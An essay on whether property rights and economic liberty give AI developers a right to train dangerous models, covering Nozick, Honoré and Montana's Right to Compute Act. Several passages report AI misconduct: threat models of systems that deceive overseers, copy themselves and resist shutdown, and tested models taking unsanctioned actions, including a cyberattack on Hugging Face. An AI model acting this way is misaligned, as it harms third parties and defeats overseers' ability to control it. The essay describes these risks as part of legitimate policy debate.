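# Economic liberty and property rights as grounds for building risky AI systems

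## The argument from ownership to a right to build

Economic liberty is the freedom to work, trade, make contracts, own productive property and run a business. Philosophers and courts have long argued over how far it extends when one person's enterprise endangers other people, and artificial intelligence is an unusually large case. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, use their own money and staff, and compute (chips, and processing time on them) that they own or rent. Some of their senior researchers believe the resulting systems could kill everyone. A defender of the developers can accept that the danger exists and still argue that the machines and the labour are theirs, and that nobody needs permission to use their own property.

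Spelled out, that answer has six steps:

1. People own themselves and their labour.
2. Developers acquired their chips, buildings and models justly.
3. Owners may use what they own as they like unless they violate someone's rights.
4. Training or deploying a model imposes at most a risk on other people.
5. Imposing a risk is not itself a violation of anyone's rights.
6. So no one may forcibly stop the developers.

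The argument from ownership does not depend on AI turning out well. Someone who defends frontier development by pointing to new medicines and economic growth has to weigh those gains against the dangers, which may outweigh them. The argument from ownership avoids this weighing because it belongs to the libertarian tradition, which treats a right as a side constraint, meaning a limit on what anyone may do to a person, however much good would come of violating it. Its main modern source is *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who drew on John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Neither wrote about AI, so applying their premises to chips and models extends their views. Nozick also thought risk was a hard problem for a theory of this kind, and might well have rejected step 5.

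### From owning oneself to owning a data centre

Self-ownership is the view that each person has the same rights over their own body and labour that an owner has over a thing. A self-owner decides who may touch their body and what work they will do, and may sell that work for wages. Nozick's formal list of principles leaves these rights out. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, adds them as "initial" rights, because a person's right not to be struck doesn't seem to depend on anything they did to acquire it.

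Extending ownership from bodies to external things takes a further argument, and the classic one is in Locke's *Second Treatise of Government*. Locke argued that because people own their labour, someone who mixes it with a thing still in its natural state, by picking wild apples or clearing a field, comes to own that thing, at least where enough and as good remains for others.

Almost nothing in a data centre came to its owner that way. The developer bought its chips from a manufacturer, which had bought silicon and machinery from someone else. So step 2 relies mostly on Nozick's entitlement theory, under which a person's title to a thing depends on the thing's history. A principle of just acquisition covers how someone comes to own what nobody owned before. A principle of just transfer covers how owners pass things on, such as by sale or gift. If someone has broken either principle, a principle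 of rectification determines how people's rights change to correct the injustice. In Vallentyne's example, a driver who bought a car from its rightful owner has a right to it, but a driver who stole it does not.

Nozick defended this picture with a story about the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. A million fans each pay Chamberlain 25 cents to watch him play, and he ends the season with $250,000 more than any of them. The fans had a right to their quarters and gave them freely, so Nozick asked how the outcome could be unjust. A defender of the developers can make the same argument about investors and subscribers. If they willingly supplied the money for the data centres, the size of a developer's holdings is not in itself an objection. I think that reply answers complaints about how much a developer owns, but Chamberlain's game put no bystander in danger, so the story offers little guidance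 on what an owner may do with property that does.

Developers make models partly from other people's writing, which raises a difficulty that chips don't. A writer with a good complaint about that would be disputing step 2 and asking for rectification.

Step 3 follows because the rights Nozick had in mind are negative, meaning that they specify what others may not do to a person, never what others must do for them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, people in a world without government are therefore free to do anything that doesn't transgress someone else's rights. But if the developer's engineers own themselves, so does everyone else, and the people whom an AI system might kill have the same rights over their bodies as the engineers have over theirs. Both the developer and its critics can therefore start from self-ownership, and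 which side it supports depends on what steps 4 and 5 can establish about risk.

### A liberty to build and a claim against interference

The word "right" often covers both liberties and claims. A liberty is the absence of a duty, while a claim puts a duty on other people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person is at liberty to scratch their nose if they have no duty not to, and has a claim if others must not interfere. The liberty and the claim go together in this example, as in most everyday talk of rights, but a person can have a liberty without a matching claim. When two people spot a lost coin with no traceable owner, each is at liberty to pick it up, but neither has a claim that the other stand back.

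A right to build AI needs both a liberty and a claim. Steps 3 to 5 supply the liberty, because if they hold, the developer owes no one a duty not to train its model. Steps 1 and 2 supply the claim, because stopping a developer by force means restraining its staff or seizing its machines, which interferes with the bodies and property those steps protect. Libertarians usually add the non-aggression principle, the rule that people may use force only against someone who has started using force against persons or property. If the developer has only created a risk, and creating a risk isn't aggression, then anyone who takes over its data centre by force is the aggressor.

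This claim covers little besides force. A chipmaker that declines to sell takes nothing the developer owns, and neither does an engineer who resigns (leaving aside any contract they have signed). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" and urged researchers still at AI laboratories to consider calling for different conditions. Such departures might slow a developer down, but they don't violate its property rights.

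### Permissibility, force and law

People in this debate tend to conflate three questions: whether building a dangerous model is morally permissible, whether anyone may stop it by force, and whether a court would protect it. The six steps address only the second.

Vallentyne shows that an act can be wrong even when nobody may use force to prevent it. If a man owes his mother a duty to attend her birthday party, he wrongs her by staying away, but nobody may drag him there. Vallentyne reads Nozick's theory of justice as a theory of enforceable duties that people owe to individuals, which he calls "but a small part of morality". On that reading, a developer could act very badly in training a model even though nobody may use force to stop it. So even if every step of the argument from ownership is true, a company cannot cite its property rights to show that it is doing nothing wrong.

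Legal rights are separate from moral rights. Judges apply statutes, precedents and constitutions, which may allow a legislature to ban what Nozick thought nobody could rightly ban, or may protect conduct that almost everyone condemns. A statute that closes a data centre doesn't show that Nozick's theory is wrong, but the owner can't use the theory as a defence in court.

Even on the question of force, step 6 doesn't follow as easily as it seems to, and one gap concerns timing. Vallentyne extends Nozick's principle of rectification to include prevention, because a theory of rights has to cover cases such as an innocent person defending themselves against an attempted killing. Someone could accept that a training run violates no right while it is under way and still hold that people may use force to prevent the violation it is likely to lead to. A defender of the developers then needs a standard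 for how likely and how imminent a violation must be before people may act to prevent it, and the six steps don't include one.

The other gap concerns how strong property rights are. Nozick held that rights are very nearly absolute, but left open whether people may override them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Vallentyne thinks that rights may be weaker. He suggests that it may be permissible to take a person's gun without asking in order to protect ten innocent people from a murderer. The gun's owner has done nothing wrong, but the need to protect the ten overrides the owner's right, and whoever takes the gun probably has a duty to apologise or compensate. Vallentyne doesn't discuss data centres, but if his judgement about the gun applies to them, step 6 can fail even if steps 1 to 5 hold, provided the danger is grave and likely enough. The argument was meant to make the size of the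 danger irrelevant, but on either of these points the size matters.

### How large the risk is

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) sorts fears about AI into a few groups. People might use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. An autonomous system might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist being shut down. In the worst case, AI improves AI faster than anyone can follow, and its makers lose control of the outcome.

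Estimates of the probability vary, and they are personal judgements. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. In September 2026 he publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Nolan reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He called the risk from existing models "low" but worried about systems that might soon improve themselves, according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting. Axios reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given a range of 10 to 20 percent. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe.

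Other observers are not convinced. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), the technology journalist Carl Franzen writes that he worries much more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. His uncertainty seems reasonable because, as Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

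The closest thing to an outside check concerns models that already exist. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low, up from "very low" in February. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities, was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, found its report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light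 and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing.

Hubinger's 10 percent estimate and METR's "low" rating are compatible, since Hubinger's figure covers a decade of systems that nobody has built yet. METR's reassurance will also be short-lived, because it depends on the models' limits, which developers are working to remove. The disputed right is a right to keep building, so Hubinger's forecast matters more than METR's assessment of July's models, but it also has the least evidence behind it.

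Recent events bear more directly on step 4. Nolan reports that models under internal test at OpenAI and Anthropic have taken unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. Breaking into another company's computers is a plausible example of a boundary crossing, Nozick's term for an act that enters the area a person's rights protect, such as their body or property. If it is one, "at most a risk" understates what testing and deployment already do. A defender of the argument can concede this, have the developer pay for the damage, and still apply step 4 to a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

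### Where each step meets its test

Disputes over the land, power and text used for AI test step 2, the claim that the property was justly acquired. Three other cases concern step 3, the claim that owners may use their property as they like. Montana's Right to Compute Act puts something close to this claim into state law. The case of a privately owned computing cluster raises the question of which limits are already part of ownership. *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case about a reservoir that flooded a neighbour's mine, concerns who pays when a dangerous use of land causes damage.

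Nozick's example of a dangerous factory tests steps 4 and 5 together. The strongest support for step 5 comes from the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard, who denied in his writing on pollution that risk alone amounts to aggression. If step 5 fails, one might still defend the conclusion that nobody may stop developers by proposing that they pay everyone they endanger.

American laws against storing gunpowder and operating breweries test step 6, because the state used force to shut down these uses of property. *Lochner v New York*, the German rulings on pharmacies and nuclear plants, and Article 16 of the EU Charter, on the freedom to conduct a business, test whether a court would restrain the state, the legal counterpart of step 6. *Lochner* and the pharmacy ruling are also the closest to step 1, because *Lochner* concerned the hours a baker could agree to work and the pharmacy ruling concerned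 a pharmacist's freedom to practise an occupation.

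## Montana's Right to Compute Act

In 2025 Montana became the first US state to write into law, for computers, a version of step 3, the claim that owners may use their property as they like. The state Senate passed the bill 50–0 and the House passed it 61–38; all 38 votes against it came from Democrats (Olness and Dietrich, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April.

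The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) starts from two rights in the state constitution: the right to acquire, possess and protect property (Article II, section 3) and freedom of expression (Article II, section 7). According to the Act's findings, these "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computational resources. The Act defines those resources very broadly, including hardware, software, algorithms, networks and machine learning, so a schoolchild's laptop and a frontier developer's data centre have the same protection.

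### The rule and the duty that comes with it

The Act requires government restrictions on owning or using computational resources "for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The wording follows strict scrutiny, the demanding test that US courts apply to laws burdening fundamental rights such as free speech. Since the 1930s, courts have left economic policy mostly to legislatures. They judge most business regulation by rational-basis review, which upholds a law if it could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose. The essay *The Right to Compute* criticizes this test for letting a judge supply a justification that the legislature never offered. Montana's rule requires the government to provide the justification and the evidence for it.

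A compelling interest, as the Act defines it, is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The Act gives four examples:

- ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content
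- preventing or abating nuisances from physical data centres, meaning unreasonable interference with other people's land or with the public's rights

The list does not include catastrophic risk, but it is open-ended. One of the Act's recitals also notes industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety".

The Act puts one duty on users of AI. When a "critical" AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, whoever deploys the system must develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The deployer may write the policy after the system is already running, and the Act sets no penalty for failing to write one. An earlier version of the bill required shutdown capabilities, but legislators replaced that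 requirement with the policy. *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (Lee and Castro, 2025) and *Montana Just Guaranteed a Right to Compute* (Zhukova, 2025) both describe the Act as requiring a way for humans to take back control, but the enacted text does not require this. The duty also doesn't apply to the company that trained the model, so it does nothing about dangers that arise in training.

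### A cap on training compute

Suppose Montana banned any training run that used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that a legislature might regulate by compute because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, so it can serve as a proxy for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 both used compute thresholds, but to trigger duties such as reporting, not to ban training. No court has considered such a ban under Montana's Act, so the only guide is the Act's wording.

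A developer could easily show that the cap restricts its use of computational resources. The Act covers use by an owner's "invitees" as well as by the owner, and a developer that rents chips from a cloud company is probably an invitee.

The phrase "lawful purposes" is harder to interpret. A court would probably ask whether the developer's purpose was lawful apart from the restriction under challenge. Under that test, training a model to sell it is a lawful purpose, but training one to defraud people is not. Lee and Castro read the phrase as protecting only what existing state and federal law permits. But once Montana had enacted the cap, the cap would be existing law, and a training run above it would be illegal. If that made the developer's purpose unlawful, the Act would protect nothing, because a government could avoid it simply by banning the activity.

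The Act is also unclear about which restrictions it covers. Its operative rule applies to a restriction "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", while its findings refer to "any restrictions". A developer would argue that every restriction on computing infringes those rights. The state could answer that the infringement clause is an extra condition, and that the developer must first show a real burden on both its property and its expression.

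If the developer got past these points, the state would have to defend the cap. Preventing an AI system from killing large numbers of people is an interest of the highest order if anything is, so the dispute would be about the evidence and how well the cap served that interest. The state could cite Hubinger's forecast, and the developer could cite METR's review of existing models. A judge might conclude that neither side had proved its case, and under the Act the developer would then win, leaving the public exposed if the system turned out to be dangerous.

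The state would also struggle to show narrow tailoring. A cap of this kind stops a very large but harmless training run, such as one for weather forecasting, and misses a dangerous model that better methods allow a developer to train below the cap. Requiring safety tests above the threshold would restrict developers less. And since a developer could train the same model in Wyoming, the state might not be able to show that a cap in Montana alone protected anyone. A flat cap would probably fail, while a duty to test would have a much better chance. Stronger evidence could change the result, for example if evaluators showed that models above a certain size escaped control and that no test caught the problem in time.

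So the Act is much weaker than step 3, because under Montana's rule a large and well-evidenced danger is reason enough to stop the owner, even before any violation occurs.

### Later statutes and federal law

The Act can't bind future legislatures because it is an ordinary statute, even though its text covers "any law" and every branch of state government. Legislators could repeal it, or pass a cap and specify that the cap applies despite the Act. Even if they didn't specify this, courts generally follow the later and more specific of two conflicting statutes. The Act may be tested soon, as state senator Boldman writes in *Montana Should Be the First State to Ban Data Centers* that her first request for the 2027 session is a bill to ban large data centres statewide. If that bill passed, the Act alone would be unlikely to protect a large data centre.

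The owner would then have to argue that the ban violated the constitution itself. The Act's findings support that argument, but judges interpret the constitution for themselves and may not find a right to compute in clauses written long before anyone proposed one.

The Act therefore constrains cities, counties and state agencies most, because they can't repeal it. Montana had already used this approach for cryptocurrency. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025) bars local governments from keeping digital asset mining businesses out of industrial zones. The Ohio General Assembly's pending *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is more explicit than Montana's statute about whom it restrains. It restricts state agencies and local governments and expressly excludes the general assembly.

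The Act covers only state and local government and disclaims any effect on federal law, which the US Constitution makes supreme in any case. A developer fighting a cap from Congress would need a federal constitutional argument. *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?*, an opinion article in Scientific American, sketches one based on free speech. People use generative AI to produce prose, images and music, so a cap on AI computation might limit expression. This argument would help a developer, but it doesn't show that ownership gives anyone a right to build.

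### The case for a right to compute

Advocates of these laws want governments to regulate what people do with computers rather than the computers themselves. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute describes the computer as an amplifier of human thought, like the abacus and the slide rule. He sees a right to compute as an old right applied to a new tool, much as the First Amendment's protection of speech extends to the internet. Fraud and harassment stay illegal, but governments can't ban a model merely because it is new or powerful. Barkley thinks small firms and universities need that assurance before they invest.

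*Right to Compute Explained*, by Barkley and Chinault, particularly objects to compute thresholds. It imagines officials telling a family that its home server is too powerful to run without approval. Its real example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Barkley and Chinault concede that the bill's thresholds were meant for the largest developers, but they fear the precedent. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not affect the imagined family, since a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,000 years to reach it. The worry about precedent is reasonable, but it is an argument against low thresholds, and a court applying Montana's test could strike down a low threshold and still uphold a high one.

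The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, adopted its own version in August 2025, four months after Montana's became law. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* repeats Montana's rule word for word but omits the separate infrastructure duty. Morabito gives ALEC's reasons in *Jake Morabito Testimony in New Hampshire*. He told legislators that such a law "flips the burden of proof from the citizen to the government" and directs agencies towards "tangible, proven threats". He denied that it would give unlimited permission for harmful conduct.

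That standard works for dangers that appear on a small scale first. A few cases of AI-assisted fraud, for example, would give a legislature the proof it needs to act. The standard works badly for extinction, because nobody would be left to act on the proof or punish the developer. The advocates fairly reply that officials could use speculation about disaster to ban almost any technology. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that a government should need evidence of a catastrophic danger before it acts, but shouldn't have to wait for the catastrophe to happen.

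Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank, comes close to accepting this. In the institute's *‘Right-to-Compute’ Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, he says he has advocated "freedom to innovate" for 34 years, though he had no part in writing the original bill. His book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that governments should allow experiments with new technology unless opponents make a compelling case that serious harm will result. But Thierer accepts some precaution against threats that are tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Human extinction would be irreversible and catastrophic. Hubinger and sceptics such as Franzen disagree about whether the threat from AI is tangible and immediate, so Thierer's principle does not settle whether a developer may go ahead.

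The philosopher John Tomasi offers a deeper reason for protecting enterprise this strongly. The political philosopher John Rawls counted the free choice of occupation and the ownership of personal property among the basic liberties, but left out the ownership of productive property and broad freedom of contract. In *Free Market Fairness* (2012), Tomasi argues that Rawls should have included them. People shape their lives through their work and businesses as much as through religion or politics, and someone who builds up her own dog-grooming shop has shaped her life in a way that a well-paid employee may not have. If Tomasi is right, courts undervalue economic liberty when they give it only rational-basis review, and Montana's stricter test looks like a correction.

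Tomasi did not write about frontier AI, and his argument doesn't extend easily to it. It concerns what running a business means to a person, and it isn't clear how much of that a corporation with thousands of shareholders can claim. The tradition he works in also allows a government to restrict one basic liberty to protect others, and a training run that might kill everyone threatens all the liberties of everyone else. Even if economic liberty ranked as high as free speech, it would not include a right to gamble with other people's lives, because free speech has never included one.

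### What else Article II, section 3 protects

The legislature took only the words about property from section 3. The full section lists inalienable rights, starting with the right to "a clean and healthful environment" and then the rights to pursue life's basic necessities, to enjoy and defend life and liberty, to acquire, possess and protect property, and to seek safety, health and happiness "in all lawful ways". It ends with the statement that in enjoying these rights "all persons recognize corresponding responsibilities".

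The section gives a developer less than the Act's findings imply. Its property clause covers acquiring, possessing and protecting property but does not mention use, and the legislature added "make use of" in its findings. Step 3 needs a right to use property, since nobody objects to a developer owning idle chips. People endangered by a model can also invoke the section, because it protects their lives and safety as well as the developer's property. A state defending a compute cap could therefore claim to be protecting constitutional rights of equal rank.

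Two decisions of the Montana Supreme Court strengthen the state's position, although neither involved AI. In *Montana Environmental Information Center v. Department of Environmental Quality* (1999), a dispute over water containing arsenic, the court held that the environmental right is fundamental and preventive, so Montanans could rely on it before dead fish appeared in their rivers. In *Montana Cannabis Industry Association v. State* (2012), the court held that the right to pursue employment does not include a right to a particular line of business free of state regulation. A judge could extend the first decision's preventive reasoning from clean water to safety, and the second's reasoning from marijuana sellers to AI developers. Neither step is certain, but both are at least as natural as finding a right to compute in the property clause.

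Other critics attack the drafting. Zhukova objects that the Act creates no oversight body and no penalties, which leaves disputes to litigation. She has a point. The Act also never defines "consequential decision", although it classes an AI system as "critical" if it makes or substantially influences one. Local officials report confusion. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, describes public opposition to a proposed 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, where the commission's chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

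An earlier court ruling about wind farms has added to that confusion. Drew (2026), in *Counties take different approaches to data center regulation*, reports that the ruling led lawyers for Yellowstone County to doubt a proposed voter initiative. In the same week, despite the Act, Missoula County imposed a one-year moratorium on building or expanding data centres, citing energy and water use among other concerns.

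Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports the complaint that these laws mainly serve large corporations. This is largely true of protection from compute caps, since only a few companies train models large enough to be affected by them. That weakens the argument, often made by advocates, that the law protects families and home servers, though it doesn't show that the companies are wrong about their rights.

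### Other states and the first lawsuit

Other states have been slower to follow than advocates hoped. Barkley and Chinault's survey lists Montana's as the only enacted law. New Hampshire considered the strongest version, a constitutional amendment that would have bound the legislature, but LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows that the state House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026. An ordinary New Hampshire bill modelled on Montana's went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Idaho's bill, which would have barred state and local laws that disrupt the development or use of AI, never left committee. FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* records that Ohio's bill got further, with a House committee approving an amended version on 10 June 2026, but that the full House had not passed it by August. Legislators have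 also introduced a bill in South Carolina, and Gizmodo lists South Dakota among the states considering one.

Montana's courts have had few chances to interpret the Act. *Citizens group gets temporary reprieve in Butte-Silver Bow data center lawsuit* (Drew, 2026) describes two disputes over local ballot initiatives on data centres. The main issue in both was the deadline for collecting signatures.

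CubCloud AI, a company in Missoula, sued the city under the Act on 4 November 2026. *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula* (Volheim, 2026) reports that the city council had amended its zoning code in October, blocking data centre development within the city limits. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona-based group, represents the company (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). CubCloud argues that the rules prevent it from expanding, serve no compelling interest and are not narrowly tailored. Its lawyer, Dave Roland, says a ban broad enough to cover CubCloud can't be a tailored response to noise, light or pollution.

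No court is known to have ruled on the suit or applied the Act in any other case. Roland's objection would work equally well against a compute cap, which also bans a whole category because some members may be dangerous. The city has an advantage that a state defending a cap would lack, because the Act expressly lists preventing data centre nuisances as a compelling interest. If the city's blanket ban still fails, a cap based on a danger the Act does not list would be even harder to defend, unless the legislature overrode the Act by enacting the cap as a statute.

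## A privately owned computing cluster and the limits within ownership

Montana's Act protects the use of computers that people own or rent, but it doesn't specify what owning a computer includes. Step 3 assumes that owners may do anything with their property that doesn't violate someone's rights, and common descriptions of property are similar. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) describes private property as a system that allocates objects to particular people "to use and manage as they please", even if others need them more. But if ownership never included some uses, then forbidding those uses takes away nothing the owner had.

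Elon Musk's company SpaceX owns Colossus 1, a computing cluster in Memphis. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that it contains roughly 220,000 Nvidia processors. Musk's AI company, which has since become part of SpaceX, built it in 2024 to train its assistant, Grok. In May 2026 SpaceX leased it to Anthropic, a competitor.

### Honoré's eleven incidents

The standard account of what an owner has comes from "Ownership", a 1961 essay by A. M. Honoré. He later held Oxford's chair of civil law, according to the *Editorial introduction to ‘Ownership’ by A. M. Honoré (1961)* (2012). Honoré asked what belongs to the fullest kind of ownership that mature legal systems recognise, and he listed eleven "incidents":

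1. the right to possess, meaning to have exclusive control of the thing
2. the right to use it personally
3. the right to manage it, by deciding who else may use it and how
4. the right to the income from it, such as rent
5. the right to the capital, which covers selling, consuming or destroying it
6. the right to security, meaning that others generally can't take the ownership away
7. transmissibility, so that the owner's successors can inherit it
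8. absence of term, meaning that ownership has no expiry date
9. the prohibition of harmful use, often called the duty to prevent harm
10. liability to execution, which lets creditors take the thing for the owner's debts
11. residuary character, meaning that when a lesser interest such as a lease ends, the rights go back to the owner

Lawyers call this kind of account the "bundle of rights", although the prohibition of harmful use and the liability to execution are burdens rather than rights. An owner doesn't need to hold the whole bundle at once. Someone who lets a house on a ten-year lease can't live in it until the lease ends, but still owns it.

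Honoré explained the prohibition of harmful use with everyday examples. A car's owner may drive it freely, but may not run down a neighbour or drive without insurance. He thought such limits were so familiar that people rarely think of them as part of ownership, but that ownership would be a destructive force without them.

### Splitting a cluster between owner and tenant

Honoré's list fits computing clusters well, though he never discussed them. Before the lease, SpaceX had all five main rights in Colossus 1. It controlled the building, trained its own models on the chips and decided who else could run programs there. It could keep any rent, and it could sell the machines or run them until they wore out.

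Renting out compute splits these rights between the provider and the customer. The provider's staff usually keep possession of the chips, and the customer uses them by sending in programs from elsewhere. Management is divided too, since SpaceX chose Anthropic as its tenant and Anthropic chooses which models to run.

The owner keeps the income, which can be very large. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money by renting out compute. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a smaller developer, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. SpaceX also keeps the capital, but AI chips go out of date quickly, so a tenant who stays for several years uses up much of their value.

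The lease also affects who can prevent harm. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Musk reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm. Roytburg notes that it is unclear whether the contract contains any such term.

SpaceX may have to wait for the lease to end before it can take back its chips, unless the contract or a court offers a faster way. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that neither side can give the required 90 days' notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on another. If SpaceX saw a harmful use in December 2026, it might be unable to take back the chips under the first agreement until April.

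Developers that rent chips have a weaker version of the argument from ownership, since the chips aren't theirs. They can say that the owner gave them permission, but an owner can't pass on a right that it never had. If SpaceX's ownership of its chips doesn't include a right to use them harmfully, Anthropic doesn't gain that right by renting them.

### The remote-access chip rule

Governments can also regulate one incident at a time. US rules limited the shipment of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could use the same chips by renting time in another country's data centre. On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, put a new chip rule into effect. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the shipping limits this way.

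According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers the chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Compute is significant above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that adds up the power of all the chips involved. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, or less than half a percent of the number of processors in Colossus 1.

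Suppose a company in Malaysia lawfully buys several thousand of these chips for its own research, and a year later starts renting most of them to a Chinese developer. The rule treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved or changed owners. The rule applies even if the company bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

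In Honoré's terms, the rule restricts the Malaysian company's rights to manage the chips and to earn income from them. The company keeps title and possession, and can still use the chips for its own research. So a government can stop one use of a cluster without confiscating it.

However, the rule is not a precedent for restricting a dangerous training run, because it is triggered by the customer's nationality. A developer in California would not need a licence under it to train an extremely risky model for itself. The rule's existence also doesn't show that it is just. A libertarian could object that the Malaysian company has harmed nobody by renting out its own machines.

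### Nozick's knife

Nozick reached a similar limit from a moral theory. Rostill (2024), in *The Pluralities of Property*, quotes Nozick's view that the "central core" of a property right in a thing is "the right to determine what shall be done with" it. But for Nozick, an owner can choose only among the options that other people's rights leave open. He remarked that owning a knife let him leave it where he liked, but not in someone's chest.

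Owning a knife does not include a right to stab people, so it would be odd to say that the victim's right outweighs the stabber's property right. For the same reason, a developer accused of harming people with a training run cannot defend it by saying that it owns the cluster. The developer has to deny the harm or argue that it is a kind nobody has a right against, such as the loss a company suffers when a rival sells a better product.

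Whether a limit is built into ownership affects what the owner can claim when the limit is enforced. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues that a man who owns the only water hole left in a desert after the others dry up may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought isn't his fault. Nozick denies that other people's need for water overrides the man's right, because an overridden right would leave a "trace", such as a duty to make amends, and there is none here. The limit comes from the theory of property itself, which doesn't let ownership leave others worse off than if nobody had owned the water.

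That limit is about depriving people of things, so it doesn't fit an AI model that endangers people who never wanted the chips. But the distinction between overriding an owner's right and stopping a use the right never covered still applies. The person who takes the gun in Vallentyne's example overrides its owner's right, and so probably owes the owner something. If a cluster owner's rights don't include harmful uses, whoever stops such a use owes the owner nothing for losing it.

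### Whether a risky use is a harmful one

A knife in someone's chest has already harmed them, whereas a training run that may lead to catastrophe is more like practising knife-throwing beside a crowd. The developer's defenders can accept everything Honoré and Nozick say about harmful uses of property and still deny that the training run is one. Under step 4, the run imposes at most a risk, and under step 5, a risk violates nobody's rights. Honoré's list can't be used to refute them because it doesn't specify which uses are harmful, and he acknowledged that people dispute what counts as harm.

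Honoré's example of the uninsured driver does count against them. A driver who gets home safely without insurance has hurt nobody, yet Honoré included the insurance requirement among the limits on an owner. Courts can also use nuisance law to stop some uses of land before the damage is complete. So legal ownership already excludes some uses that are only risky.

But Honoré was describing legal systems, and the argument from ownership is about moral rights. A libertarian can reply that legislators added compulsory insurance to ownership and that a just system would do without it. Answering this objection requires a theory of when risk violates rights. Nozick took up that problem with his example of a dangerous factory.

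Because property rights don't permit harmful use, owning the cluster makes no difference to whether the developer may impose a risk of catastrophe. If imposing that risk violates nobody's rights, it also violates nobody's rights when the developer rents or borrows the chips, so the permission doesn't come from ownership. If it does violate people's rights, owning the chips is no excuse. Ownership can still give the developer a complaint against people who interfere.

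### Ownership as a right to exclude

Some legal theorists think it is wrong to describe ownership as a bundle of rights. James Penner argues that ownership is fundamentally one right. His "exclusion thesis", quoted in C4SIF (2025), defines the right to property as "a right to exclude others from things". Rostill explains that Penner adds the powers to let others use the thing and to give it away, and that he justifies the right and both powers by people's interest in deciding for themselves how to use things without interference. The American scholars Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith also put exclusion at the centre of property.

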